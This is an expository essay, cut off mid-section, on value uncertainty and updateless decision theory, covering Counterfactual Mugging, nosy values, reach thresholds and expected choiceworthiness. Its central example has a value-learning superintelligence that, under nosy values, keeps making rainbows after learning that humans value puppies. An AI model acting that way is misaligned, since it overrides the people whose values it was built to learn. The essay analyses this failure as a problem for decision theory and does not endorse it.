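# Should Candidate Values Care How They Fare in Worlds Where They Are Not True?

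## The question, and a case where the answer changes what is done

Value uncertainty is uncertainty about what one ought to value. A person can know exactly how hens live on a given farm and still not know how much their discomfort should count against cheap eggs. In a common model, such a person is an agent who gives each of several value hypotheses some probability of being right. A value hypothesis, or candidate value, is one complete answer to what the agent ought to value.

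For a philosopher, a moral truth that argument can uncover might make a hypothesis right. For a machine that serves people, a hypothesis is right if it correctly describes what those people value. A "world where a value is true" is a possible situation in which the relevant facts, whatever they are, make that value the right one.

Each hypothesis clearly bears on what to do in the world where it is true. It is much less clear whether it also bears on what to do in worlds where a rival is true. It might not, because a value that has turned out to be wrong is no reason to do anything. But it might, because people value few things only on the condition that the value is correct. Someone who thinks cruelty is bad might imagine a world whose true morality permits it and still hope for less cruelty there.

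The answer to this question can change which plan is best for an agent that plans ahead. Although the agent only ever lives in one world, it has to choose a plan for all the worlds it might turn out to be in.

### Acting on the posterior, acting on the prior

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it has before taking some evidence into account, and its posterior is the set it has afterwards. A policy is a plan that says what to do for each thing the agent might observe. Most accounts of rational choice describe an updateful agent, which observes the evidence, revises its probabilities, and then picks the act with the best expected result under its posterior. An updateless agent works out which policy had the best expected result under its prior, and then does what that policy prescribes for the evidence it has observed.

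The two agents behave identically in most situations. The standard case where they act differently comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on LessWrong, the forum where much of this literature first appeared. Omega, a being that never lies and can predict what people would do, has tossed a fair coin. It came up tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 after tails. Nothing else depends on whether the agent pays, and Omega will never come back.

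The updateful agent uses the posterior, under which tails is certain. Paying would lose $100 and refusing would lose nothing, so it refuses. The updateless agent uses the prior to compare policies. The policy of paying after tails is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth $0, so it pays.

Nesov grants that paying seems absurd once the coin has landed. An agent who knew of the deal in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused, which would give it an ordinary reason to pay, but the agent has no time to do this in the story. One commenter offered an everyday version in which a friend buys a $100 lottery ticket on your behalf while you are out. Only two tickets are left, one of which wins $10,000, and the friend picks the wrong one. Two readers thought that you owe the friend $100. Another objected that a friendship is itself worth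 $100 and that Omega offers no friendship.

The case is a problem for the established theories of choice. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they cause, and evidential decision theory ranks them by what they are evidence for. As the forum's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* points out, an agent following either theory refuses Omega when the request comes, even though it would have approved of agreeing beforehand. Such an agent therefore has a reason to rewrite itself before the coin lands.

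Wei Dai soon developed updateless choice into a general theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). *Timeline of decision theory* dates Nesov's post to 19 March 2009 and Wei Dai's to 13 August. Wei Dai's algorithm works out, for each output it might give, what would follow in every possible world on its list. It doesn't set a world's probability to zero when an observation rules that world out. If the choice makes no difference in that world, the world doesn't affect the comparison anyway. In the mugging the choice does make a difference, because the payout after heads depends on Omega's prediction of the choice after tails.

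The theory became known as updateless decision theory, or UDT. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, defines the later version, which chooses whole policies. Before looking at any input, the algorithm computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs. It selects the mapping with the highest expected utility and, when it receives an input, returns the output that mapping assigns.

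Despite its name, an updateless (UDT) agent can respond to evidence. Its policy can make its actions depend on what it sees, and it follows such a policy when doing so has the highest expected utility under the prior. In Wei Dai's second example, an urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and before each draw the agent has to state the probability of red, with a score that rewards accurate probabilities. The best policy under the prior is to state the share of red balls among those still in the urn. That share is one half at first, then four ninths if the first ball is red, and so on. A Bayesian who updated after every draw would give the same answers.

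The prior has to be sensible, though. Another commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who pays $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If an agent expects to meet No-mega with probability q and Omega otherwise, paying is the better policy only if 4,950 × (1 − q) is greater than 10,000 × q, which by this report's calculation requires q to be below about a third. Possibilities in an updateless agent's prior keep influencing its choices even after it observes that they are false. This is mostly a curiosity when the possibilities are strange beings, but it can determine everything the agent does when they are different values.

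### Puppies and rainbows

Abram Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) gives such a case. It starts from two beliefs that a person might well hold together. One is that a machine superintelligence should use UDT, because an updateful one would have reason to rewrite itself. The other is that it should do value learning (learning from evidence what to value), because human values are too complicated to write down. These beliefs seem to clash because value learning sounds like updating, and UDT never updates.

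Suppose that before the builders switch the machine on, they have narrowed human values down to two equally likely hypotheses: humans value rainbows, or they value puppies. If humans value rainbows, a universe full of rainbows is worth 100 and a universe full of puppies is worth 0. If they value puppies, a universe full of puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to make, and a universe full of rainbows is worth 0. Within three seconds of starting up, the machine will have observed humans enough to know which hypothesis is true.

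Demski models this as a single utility function that scores the world by rainbows or by puppies, depending on which of them humans value. There are four policies. Always making puppies is worth 90 with probability one half and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 45. Always making rainbows is worth 100 with probability one half and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 50. Making the wrong thing in each world is worth 0. Making rainbows in rainbow-world and puppies in puppy-world has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95.

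So the clash disappears, because following the evidence is one of the available policies and has by far the highest expected value under the prior. An updateless machine adopts that policy, just as it would revise its forecasts about the urn.

The discussion so far assumed that rainbows matter only in rainbow-world and puppies only in puppy-world, an assumption Demski then drops. A "nosy neighbor" is a value hypothesis under which, if it is true, what happens in worlds where it is false also matters. This is possible if, for example, each world contains facts about what the machine would have done in the other. Suppose both hypotheses are fully nosy, so that if rainbows are the right thing to value, a rainbow in puppy-world counts as much as one in rainbow-world, and likewise for puppies.

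Always making puppies now scores 90 in each of two worlds if puppies are right, and nothing if they are not, for an expected value of 90. Always making rainbows has an expected value of 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100. Following the evidence produces one universe of rainbows, which counts if rainbows are right, and one universe of puppies, which counts if puppies are right, so its expected value is still 95. The perverse policy of doing the opposite of what the evidence supports also produces one universe of each, so its expected value is 95 too.

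| Policy | Each value counts only its own world | Each value counts both worlds fully |
|---|---|---|
| Always puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Swap: the wrong thing in each world | 0 | 95 |
| Follow the evidence | 95 | 95 |

A UDT machine with these values makes rainbows whatever it observes. It still learns what humans value within three seconds of starting up, but this knowledge has no effect on what it makes.

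In the right-hand column, making rainbows in puppy-world adds 0.5 × 100 = 50 to the expected score, and making puppies there adds 0.5 × 90 = 45. The amounts are also 50 and 45 in rainbow-world, so making rainbows is the better choice in both. This also explains why following the evidence ties with swapping. Each produces one universe of rainbows and one of puppies, and with full nosiness it doesn't matter which world gets which.

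Always making rainbows wins by only 100 to 95, and the agent takes a large risk for that margin. If humans do value puppies, this policy gives them nothing in either world, whereas following the evidence would have given them 90. Demski sees this as a failure of value learning and calls it an avoidable catastrophe for puppy-loving humans. A commenter under *Geometric UDT* saw no failure, because if satisfying either hypothesis counts the same in both universes, there is no point in finding out which universe this is, and rainbows are easier to make. Both sides accept the arithmetic, so it can't settle their disagreement.

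### How much reach it takes

Full nosiness is an extreme assumption, since someone might well care about worlds where their values are false, but less than about worlds where they are true. A value's reach, k, is the weight, from 0 to 1, that it gives to a world where it is false relative to one where it is true. This report introduces reach and the arithmetic that follows. Demski's two versions are the cases k = 0 and k = 1.

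If p is the prior probability that rainbows are the right value, then in puppy-world making rainbows adds p × k × 100 to the expected score and making puppies adds (1 − p) × 90. At even odds these are 50k and 45, so the agent makes rainbows in puppy-world once k is greater than 0.9. Summed over both worlds, always making rainbows scores 50 + 50k, always making puppies scores 45 + 45k, swapping (puppies in rainbow-world and rainbows in puppy-world) scores 95k, and following the evidence scores 95 for any k.

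The threshold is as high as 0.9 only because the odds were even and the two payoffs nearly equal. Few people who care about other worlds at all would care about them nine tenths as much as about their own, but different odds or payoffs can lower the threshold. In general, the agent makes rainbows in puppy-world when k exceeds 0.9 × (1 − p) / p, and it makes puppies in rainbow-world when k exceeds (100 / 90) × p / (1 − p). The first can happen only if p is above 9/19, or about 0.47, and the second only if p is below it.

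| Prior probability that rainbows are right | Reach above which the evidence changes nothing | What the agent then makes in both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | Puppies |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | Puppies |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | Rainbows |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | Rainbows |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | Rainbows |
| 0.99 | 0.009 | Rainbows |

If an agent starts out 99 percent confident in rainbows, a reach of only about 0.01 is enough to keep it making them after it learns for certain that puppies were right. With a reach of zero, conclusive evidence would make it switch to puppies from any prior short of certainty. Lopsided payoffs can also lower the reach required. At even odds, the threshold is the puppy payoff divided by the rainbow payoff, so if a universe of rainbows were worth 9,000 instead of 100, a reach above 0.01 would be enough.

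The two hypotheses can have different reaches, and in each world only the reach of the false one matters. If rainbows have a reach of 1 and puppies a reach of 0, at even odds, the agent makes rainbows everywhere. In puppy-world rainbows outweigh puppies by 50 to 45, as before, and in rainbow-world nothing counts in favor of puppies. A value with a reach of 0 can therefore lose even in the world where it is true, if its rival has a reach above 0. If the reaches are swapped, the agent follows the evidence, because the 45 that puppies now contribute in rainbow-world is less than the 50 from rainbows.

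That last result depends on how weight is counted. As defined here, reach adds weight. A value with full reach counts for 1 in each of two worlds, while a value with none counts for 1 only in its own. One could instead hold each value's total weight fixed, so that any weight it places on other worlds is subtracted from the weight it places on its own. Participants in a 2018 LessWrong discussion found something like this plausible. If both values have the same reach, the change makes no difference, because it shrinks both sides of the comparison by the same factor and leaves the threshold at 0.9. If only the rainbow hypothesis is nosy and its weight is split evenly between the worlds, rainbows in puppy-world add 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25 against 45 for puppies, so the agent makes puppies there. Part of the trouble with nosy values may therefore come from letting them count more in total. Holding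 the total fixed removes that part while still letting values apply beyond their own worlds, but the trouble remains when every hypothesis is nosy.

### Why the stakes decide between posterior and prior

The puppies and rainbows have a simple structure underneath, and it carries over to any number of values and any kind of evidence. Let P(v) be the prior probability of value v, let e stand for a piece of evidence the agent might see, and let u_v(a) be how good act a is according to v. Let c_v(e) be the stake of v in what the agent does on seeing e. Then the score of a policy is

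Σ_e Σ_v P(v) × c_v(e) × u_v(act on e)

where the sums run over all the possible pieces of evidence and all the values. The act on one piece of evidence appears only in the terms for that piece, so the agent can find the best policy one piece at a time. For each e it picks the act a with the largest value of

Σ_v P(v) × c_v(e) × u_v(a).

Suppose each value counts only the world where it is true. What the agent does on seeing e then matters to v only as often as e occurs in v's world, so the stakes are c_v(e) = P(e given v). By Bayes' rule, P(v) × P(e given v) equals P(e) × P(v given e). The factor P(e) is the same for every act, so it can't affect which is best. Dropping it leaves Σ_v P(v given e) × u_v(a), the expected value of the act under the posterior. An agent that chose its policy in advance, using only its prior, therefore does what an updateful agent would do.

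If c_v(e) is the same for every v, it factors out of the sum, leaving Σ_v P(v) × u_v(a), the expected value under the prior. This does not depend on e, so the best act is the same whatever the agent sees, and the agent has learned nothing about values that it can use. It may still learn useful facts about how the world works, such as how the weather behaves if it is committed to making rainbows.

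So an updateless agent still learns what to value if each of its candidate values concerns only what happens in the world where that value is true.

Partial reach falls in between, and the formula shows how. With reach k, the stake of v on evidence e is P(e given v) plus k times the sum of P(e given w) over the other values w. Put that into the score and rearrange, and the quantity the agent maximises on seeing e becomes

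(1 − k) × P(e) × (posterior expectation of the act) + k × T(e) × (prior expectation of the act)

where T(e) is the sum of P(e given v) over all the values. More reach means more of the prior in the blend.

Under the blend, doubtful evidence is also easier to override than conclusive evidence. Suppose the machine starts from even odds, and its reading of humans, which is right 90 percent of the time, points to puppies. Making puppies then scores 40.5 + 4.5k and making rainbows scores 5 + 45k, so rainbows win once k passes about 0.88. If the reading is right 60 percent of the time, the scores are 27 + 18k and 20 + 30k, and the threshold drops to about 0.58. Much of people's evidence about what they ought to value is probably closer to the 60 percent reading than to the 90 percent one.

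The derivation depends on two assumptions. The same acts must be available whatever the evidence, and the utilities of different values must be measured in common units, so that 100 for rainbows can be compared with 90 for puppies. The first is only a simplification, but the second is a substantive assumption that some writers on moral uncertainty reject.

*Cake or Death*, a forum essay on value learning, contains a rule of the first kind, in which each value counts only where it holds. For every possible world and every possible utility function, the agent multiplies the utility the function assigns to that world by the probability that the function is correct there and by the probability of the world, then adds up the results. A utility function contributes nothing in worlds where it is certainly incorrect. This rule gives the left-hand column of the puppies and rainbows table.

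### Where the question comes from

The question grew out of an argument about moral uncertainty in general. In January 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a method, devised with Toby Ord, that treats a choice under moral uncertainty as a negotiation between moral theories. The economist Robin Hanson replied that ordinary expected utility would do. Wei Dai's *Value Uncertainty and the Singleton Scenario* (2010) narrowed the dispute to agents who are sure that only consequences matter but unsure of their utility function, and gave an example in which the two methods recommend opposite projects. In the comments, one reader objected that negotiating values would never give anything up to learn which of them is right. A reply proposed that each value's delegate make predictions as if that value were correct, which gives each value exactly the stake P(e given v). By 2018 LessWrong contributors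 were discussing "nosy" values, using the example of whether vegetarianism cares about meat-eating only if vegetarianism is right, or regardless. Demski argued in a 2024 essay that updateless agents need some way to revise the prior they act on, and followed it in 2025 with *Geometric UDT*, which credits a contributor who writes as Diffractor with discovering and naming nosy neighbors.

There are three proposed answers. The first is to count each value only in the world where it is true. This leads an agent to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which is the average of how good an act is according to each moral theory, weighted by each theory's probability given the evidence. The second is to give each value a stake in every world. If each value counts equally in every world, the agent permanently weights the values by its prior, whatever evidence it sees. The third is to let the values bargain.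 *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) proposes a moral parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's confidence in it. Demski suggests bargaining over the whole policy before any evidence arrives.

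## The view that a value counts only in the world where it is true

Most philosophers who write about moral uncertainty start from something like this view. They rarely state it, because their question is about a person who has to act before finding out which moral theory is right, not about other worlds. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a pleasant restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts about the nets but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she doesn't know whether she has to give the money away.

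For each theory that Alice takes seriously, MacAskill and colleagues ask how choiceworthy each option is. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. Some theories only rank options, but many allow at least rough numbers, and where the numbers are good enough the default rule is to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

EC(A) = Σ_T P(T) × CW_T(A)

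Here P(T) is the agent's probability that theory T is true, and CW_T(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A according to T. T can also be any value hypothesis that scores options. Under this rule, a machine choosing between making puppies and making rainbows before it has observed any humans would make rainbows, because their expected score is 50 and that of puppies is 45.

### A compromise that neither theory ranks first

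Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* defends a different rule but gives a clear example of what can happen under this one. An agent gives theory T1 a probability of 0.51 and theory T2 0.49, and has three options.

| Option | Score on T1 (probability 0.51) | Score on T2 (probability 0.49) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −10 | 0.2 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 9 |
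| C | −10 | 10 | −0.2 |

The expected choiceworthiness of A is 0.51 × 10 + 0.49 × (−10) = 0.2. For B it is 0.51 × 9 + 0.49 × 9 = 9, and for C it is 0.51 × (−10) + 0.49 × 10 = −0.2. B has by far the highest expected choiceworthiness, although neither theory ranks it first. Following the more probable theory would mean choosing A, and accepting a 49 percent chance of doing something terrible to gain one point over B if T1 is true. By this report's calculation, A overtakes B only when the probability of T1 passes 0.95.

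Lloyd also gives a case where following the most probable theory looks even worse. Ninety-eight theories, each with a probability of 0.01, rank option A best and option B worst. A ninety-ninth theory, with a probability of 0.02, ranks B best and A worst. An agent who follows the most probable theory therefore chooses B, despite being 98 percent sure that it is the worst option.

In the table, B's 9 under T1 counts if T1 is true, and its 9 under T2 counts if T2 is true. The table doesn't include B's value under T2 in a world where T1 is true. Adding such values wouldn't change the ranking if the agent has to do the same thing in both worlds, because a reach of k multiplies all three totals by 1 + k. The choice between zero and positive reach matters only when the agent can learn something before acting.

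Suppose the agent learns for certain that T2 is true. With zero reach, it drops the compromise and takes C, which is worth 10. If both theories have a reach of k, C scores 4.9 − 5.1k in this world and B scores 4.41 + 4.59k, so B scores higher once k passes about 0.05. At a reach of about 0.055, the agent keeps B whichever theory turns out to be true. It gives up only one point in ten by doing so. But it adopted B to avoid the risk of doing something terrible, and according to the theory it now knows to be true, that risk no longer exists.

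### Why a verdict gets its weight from the chance that it is true

The argument for zero reach starts from the fact that T1's choiceworthiness score for an option measures how strong the reasons for that option are if T1 is true, but only how strong they would have been if T1 is false. MacAskill and colleagues judge options under uncertainty by what a rational and morally conscientious agent would prefer, meaning roughly someone who cares about doing right and avoiding wrong. Such a person pays attention to T1 because it might be correct, and would have no motive to do as T1 recommends if it had no chance of being correct.

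This view matches how people treat other kinds of uncertainty. The chance of a crash is a reason to wear a seat belt, but once a driver gets home safely, the crash that didn't happen gives them no further reason to do anything. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, uses the seat belt to show why unlikely but serious possibilities deserve weight. Makins also sets out the case for treating moral uncertainty like any other: nobody uses one theory of choice for the weather and another for elections or financial markets, so using a new one for morality would require a special argument.

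The analogy supports less than it seems to, though, because how much weight a theory gets is separate from what the theory evaluates. MacAskill and colleagues allow the options to be plans of action, and a plan covers what the agent would do in several worlds. A theory could therefore score a plan partly by its results in worlds where the theory is false. Demski's nosy rainbow hypothesis does this. Its concern for those worlds changes its scores, but its weight in the sum is still one half, its probability of being right. The formula for expected choiceworthiness allows such scores.

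So the view needs a further premise, that each theory scores a plan only by what the plan does in the world where that theory is true. Whether this is plausible depends on what motivates the agent. Someone whose basic wish is to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, has no reason to want T1's recommendations followed where T1 is false. But someone whose basic wish is that animals not suffer doesn't obviously lose that wish when supposing that animal suffering is morally unimportant. The conscientious agent of the moral uncertainty literature is closer to the first. Most actual people are probably a mixture of the two.

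### Caution that needs no concern for other worlds

Part of the appeal of nosy values comes from cases that ordinary caution already covers. In one example from a forum discussion, a person thanks Zeus for revealing that cows have feelings, and adds that eating cows would still be wrong if Zeus had revealed the opposite. In another, the person thanks HAL, a fallible adviser, and adds that eating cows would probably still be wrong if a glitch had made HAL deny that they have feelings. The participant who gave these examples thought the remark about Zeus was irrational and the remark about HAL was valid. The HAL case requires only two possible worlds, one of them a world where eating cows is fine, and unreliable evidence about which is real.

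Suppose, for example, that the person starts with even odds on whether cows feel, and HAL is right 95 percent of the time. Eating a cow brings a pleasure of 1 and, if cows feel, a harm of 100. If HAL reports that cows don't feel, there is still a 5 percent chance that they do. The expected harm is then 5, which outweighs the pleasure, so the person doesn't eat the cow, even though no value has had any influence outside its own world. If a second adviser, independent of HAL and equally reliable, also reported that cows don't feel, the chance that they do would fall to about 1 in 362 and the expected harm to about 0.28, so the person could eat the cow.

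The pair makes zero reach look better than it should, because whether cows feel is an ordinary fact. If they feel nothing, there is no suffering for anybody's values to object to. In a fairer comparison, Zeus, who is never wrong, would reveal that the suffering of cows doesn't matter. Starting again from even odds, with reach k for the hypothesis that it does matter, eating the cow scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × k × (1 − 100) = 0.5 − 49.5k. A reach of just over 0.01 is enough to make the score negative and rule out eating the cow. No further testimony can change that, because better evidence reduces only the caution that comes from doubt, not the caution that comes from reach.

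If an agent gives weight to small chances of serious harm, a theory that is almost certainly false can determine what the agent does when the stakes under that theory are high enough. Makins calls this well-known problem "swamping", and other writers call it fanaticism. A theory with a probability of 0.001 on which one option is better by 1,000,000 adds 1,000 to the case for that option. A rival with a probability of 0.999 on which the other option is better by 100 adds only 99.9 to the case for that one. Zero reach doesn't prevent this, but the problem ends if evidence refutes the theory, because a refuted theory has no weight. With a reach of k, the refuted theory would still add 1,000k, which would outweigh the rival for any k above about 0.1.

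The rule also needs a common unit. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice Worthiness?*, argue for the rule when theories measure how much better one option is than another and those differences can be compared across theories. The exchange rate can decide the result. In Lloyd's example, C would narrowly beat B if one point on T2 were worth 20 points on T1. Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, argues that the expectation is undefined on very minimal definitions of a moral theory.

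Reach affects how long an agent needs the exchange rate. An agent with zero reach needs it only while in doubt about which theory is true, because conclusive evidence leaves a single theory and nothing to compare it with. An agent whose values reach into each other's worlds still needs the exchange rate after it knows which theory is true.

### Updating as a kind of indifference

An agent can leave a possible world out of a decision either by judging that the world isn't real or by no longer caring about what happens there. People usually understand updating as a change in belief, where the evidence rules the world out and its probability drops to zero. Some forum writers have pointed out that a change in what the agent cares about would give the same result.

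Compare two agents who have seen evidence e. The first uses its posterior and chooses the act a with the largest value of

Σ_w P(w given e) × u(a in w)

where w ranges over possible worlds. The second keeps its prior but is indifferent to every world that e rules out. It chooses the act with the largest value of

Σ_w P(w) × u(a in w), summed only over the worlds that fit e.

The second sum is the first multiplied by P(e), and since P(e) is the same for every act, the two agents make the same choice. When Omega asks for the $100, both refuse. The second agent still gives heads its original probability of one half, but doesn't care about the $10,000 it could have received if the coin had landed heads.

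If an agent refuses to pay because it is indifferent to the worlds it has ruled out, that indifference can come in degrees. One commenter asked about an agent who cares somewhat less about those worlds but still cares. If the agent gives the heads world a weight of k relative to the tails world, it pays in Nesov's version of the mugging when 10,000k is greater than 100, which means k must be above 0.01. If the prize after heads were only $101, k would have to be above 0.99. An agent who cares half as much about the ruled-out world would therefore pay in the first case and refuse in the second.

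Both kinds of agent can act against sensible advice when a choice affects which worlds fit the evidence. In one thought experiment, Omega wakes a person in the year 2100 and hands over a button that causes a painful death. Omega does this only if either humanity has flourished and it predicted that the person would press the button, or humanity has died out and it predicted that the person wouldn't. An agent indifferent to worlds in which it never gets the button will press it, since pressing makes it nearly certain that any world it cares about is one where humanity flourished. But pressing only kills the person and has no effect on what happened to humanity. The indifferent agent also has to decide what score to give worlds it doesn't care about, and in cases like this one that score can change its choice. Ordinary expected utility doesn't have this problem, because adding a constant to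 every score doesn't affect the choice.

Neither difficulty arises in the puppies and rainbows example, because what humans value doesn't depend on the machine's policy. There, a value with zero reach is one that gives no weight to worlds where it is false. That is why an updateless agent with such values acts on its posterior, as the derivation from stakes showed.

But this reading also takes away one possible argument for the view, that a person who still cared about a ruled-out world would seem to be making a mistake about the evidence. If updating is a matter of indifference rather than of belief alone, that person merely cares about more things. Bayes' rule doesn't determine how widely to care, so a defender of zero reach has to find the reason in the values themselves.

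### Which uncertainty the expectation covers

The worlds so far have mostly differed in which value is right. Real choices also involve uncertainty about what will happen, and Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision under normative uncertainty*, show that "maximise expected value" then has more than one meaning. A 2019 preprint on the same problem, *Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty*, illustrates this with an agent who gives each of two valuations a probability of one half. A valuation is a way of scoring options, so it serves here as a moral theory.

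Option 1 guarantees an outcome worth 4 on one valuation and 0 on the other. Option 2 is a coin toss between an outcome worth 4 on both valuations and an outcome worth 0 on both. Either way, the agent faces an even chance of 4 or 0. Both valuations are risk-averse, and a gamble like this is worth 1 on each, instead of its average of 2.

| Version | What each valuation scores | Option 1 | Option 2 |
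|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The option, including uncertainty about what will happen | 2 | 1 |
| Ex post | Final outcomes only | 2 | 2 |
| Ex ante | The whole prospect, including doubt about which valuation is right | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse | Each outcome, together with doubt about which valuation is right | 1 | 2 |

"Ex ante" means before the uncertainty goes away and "ex post" means after. The standard version penalises uncertainty about what will happen but not uncertainty about values, so it ranks option 1 higher. The reverse version ranks option 2 higher, and the other two rank the options equally. According to Dietrich and Jabarian, earlier writers took the standard version for granted, and Lloyd defines expected choiceworthiness the same way.

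Two of the versions give a valuation a small role in worlds where it is false. In the ex ante version, each valuation scores a gamble with an even chance of 4 or 0, and for option 1 the 0 is what the outcome is worth if the other valuation is right. This role is much weaker than reach, because only the valuation's attitude to risk applies in its rival's world, and the outcome there still gets the rival's score. A nosy rainbow hypothesis would instead score puppy-world by the number of rainbows in it.

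Dietrich and Jabarian prove that all the versions agree if and only if the agent is certain that every valuation assigns a gamble the probability-weighted average value of its outcomes (the von Neumann-Morgenstern property). The puppies and rainbows arithmetic assumes this property, so the choice of version can't explain why nosy values lead an agent to ignore the evidence. An agent with any doubt about the property has to choose a version, and the preprint leaves open which one is right.

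### Worlds where nothing matters

The main objection to zero reach is that it makes a value irrelevant outside the world where it is true, and people don't seem to care about things in that way. In the forum discussion that included Zeus and HAL, a participant sympathetic to nosy values imagined looking at a universe that had settled on torture as good. It didn't seem obviously irrational to them to hope that a cosmic ray would strike some agent there and reverse its goals. But a universe can settle on torture by mistake. If torture is actually bad there, the value that condemns it is true in that universe, and zero reach allows the hope. The hope requires a value to have reach only if torture really is good there.

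Nihilism, the theory that nothing matters, is a cleaner test. Jacob Ross argued in *Rejecting Ethical Deflationism* (2006) that someone deciding what to do may assume such theories are false. The reason is easy to see with expected choiceworthiness, where a theory that gives every option the same score adds the same amount to every total and so can't change which is highest. Suppose the agent in Lloyd's example becomes 90 percent confident that nothing matters, gives that theory a score of 0 for every option, and divides the other 10 percent between T1 and T2 in the same proportions as before. The totals become 0.02, 0.9 and −0.02. B still has the highest total, and would at any probability of nihilism below 1.

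One technical doubt about this is that a theory on which nothing matters might give options no scores at all, rather than equal scores. The sum would then contain an undefined term, and the total might be undefined too. William MacAskill's *The Infectiousness of Nihilism* (2013) is about this worry and also argues that the principle behind Ross's argument leads to cycles of preference.

A related argument is the normative realist's wager. Normative realism is the view that there are facts about what matters that don't depend on what anyone cares about. According to the wager, nothing matters if realism is false, so a person should act as if it were true, however unlikely it seems. In *Against the Normative Realist's Wager* (2022), Joe Carlsmith imagines a demon offering a deal in which it pays a modest sum of money if realism is true and burns people alive if realism is false. The wager implies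 that one should accept at any probability of realism above zero, since the burning wouldn't matter if realism were false. Carlsmith thinks this is plainly the wrong answer, because a person can care whether people burn even if realism is false.

This is a strong reply to the wager, but not necessarily to zero reach. The wager depends on the premise that nothing matters if realism is false. One can reject that premise by adding a value hypothesis on which what one cares about is what matters in a world without independent normative facts. This hypothesis can be true only where realism is false, and there it counts in full. Suppose realism has a probability of 0.9, the money is worth 1 and the fire is worth −1,000. Accepting the deal then scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1,000) = −99.1, so the agent refuses without any value counting outside the world where it is true.

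The added hypothesis has a clear enough meaning. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, an essay that replaces talk of moral uncertainty with more precise terms, describes people as unsure of their "idealized values", the values they would arrive at if they were perfectly wise and informed. Even an anti-realist can be right or wrong about what those values are. Each possible answer is a value hypothesis, which the agent can weight by its probability as before.

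The harder case is a person who would refuse the demon's deal even supposing that no value hypothesis is true, including the one about their own idealized values. That person cares what happens in a world where their values are false. Adding another hypothesis won't capture this, because the supposition rules that one out too.

Even so, a nihilist world differs from puppy-world in having no true value for rainbows to compete with. One could therefore widen the view slightly and let each value count both where it is true and where no value is true. An agent with this wider view would turn down the demon and would still make puppies after learning that humans value puppies. So Carlsmith's example may count against a strict reach of zero, but it doesn't support letting a false value compete with a true one.

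### Whether a theory's verdict should move the agent at all

Expected choiceworthiness also relies on the assumption that an option's value according to a theory is the value the agent should attach to it if the theory is true. Nissan-Rozen (2018), in *Is Value Under Hypothesis Value?*, points out that several philosophers have implicitly adopted this assumption in work on moral uncertainty and on transformative choices, which may change what the chooser values. The assumption is trivially correct in some contexts, but Nissan-Rozen argues that it isn't in these two debates.

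An older argument concerns whether believing that something is good is enough to produce a desire for it. *Desire Expectation Invariance* takes the main issue to be whether rationality requires a particular relation between how much an agent desires something and what the agent believes about its value. If it doesn't, a person could accept that a theory is true and be only slightly moved by it. We could then infer little from a score of 10 according to T1 about what that person has reason to do, at least in the sense of "reason" that concerns getting what one wants.

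Makins turns this into an alternative rule. Where the usual rule takes the score that a theory gives an option, Makins takes how much the agent would desire the option on the supposition that the theory is true:

ED(A) = Σ_T P(T) × d(A given T)

Makins's example of a lottery winner who wants to do the right thing with the money illustrates the difference. An impartial theory, with a probability of 0.4, assigns a score of 1,000 to giving to a malaria charity and 10 to giving to family. A theory that favours family, with a probability of 0.6, assigns them 40 and 60. Expected choiceworthiness is 424 for the charity and 40 for the family, so the charity ranks higher even though the theory that favours family is more probable.

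But the winner might not be moved much by the impartial theory even if it were true. To use invented figures, suppose that if it were true, the winner's desires would be 70 for the charity and 50 for the family, and that if the other theory were true, they would match its scores. The charity then scores 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 40 = 52 and the family scores 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 60 = 56, so the money goes to the family. Makins argues that this approach makes swamping much less common and avoids the need for a common unit across theories, because all the numbers measure one person's desires. It can also handle theories that contain no numbers, such as the Ten Commandments. A drawback is that the rule gives no grounds for criticising someone who would care very little about morality even if they knew what it required. Makins accepts this, since the rule is only about pursuing one's ends efficiently.

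Makins doesn't discuss reach, but the rule offers a way to keep some concern for a false value without letting it override the evidence. Each desire is still weighted by the probability of the theory it depends on. But an agent who supposes that a theory is true can still desire things that the theory treats as unimportant. For example, a person can suppose that morality permits cruelty and find that they would still want less of it.

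In the puppies and rainbows example, suppose the agent would still have some desire for rainbows if puppies were the right value, at a fraction m of the strength it would have if rainbows were right. Once the agent knows that humans value puppies, a universe of rainbows scores 100m and a universe of puppies scores 90. Under Makins's rule, the agent makes puppies unless m is above 0.9, however confident it was in rainbows beforehand, because the leftover desire for rainbows has a fixed strength. With reach, the threshold falls to 0.009 for an agent that began 99 percent sure of rainbows, because reach multiplies the false value by its prior probability relative to the true one, which here is 99 to 1.

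## The view that a value has a stake in every world

A utility function takes a complete description of one world and returns a number, so it is not obvious how the rainbow hypothesis could give any weight to puppy-world. The hypothesis is true only in rainbow-world, and a description of rainbow-world seems to leave puppy-world out.

### How one world can contain facts about another

*Geometric UDT* defines a world as an assignment of "true" or "false" to every proposition. A utility function can score a world by counting the places in the universe for which the proposition "a puppy is here" is true.

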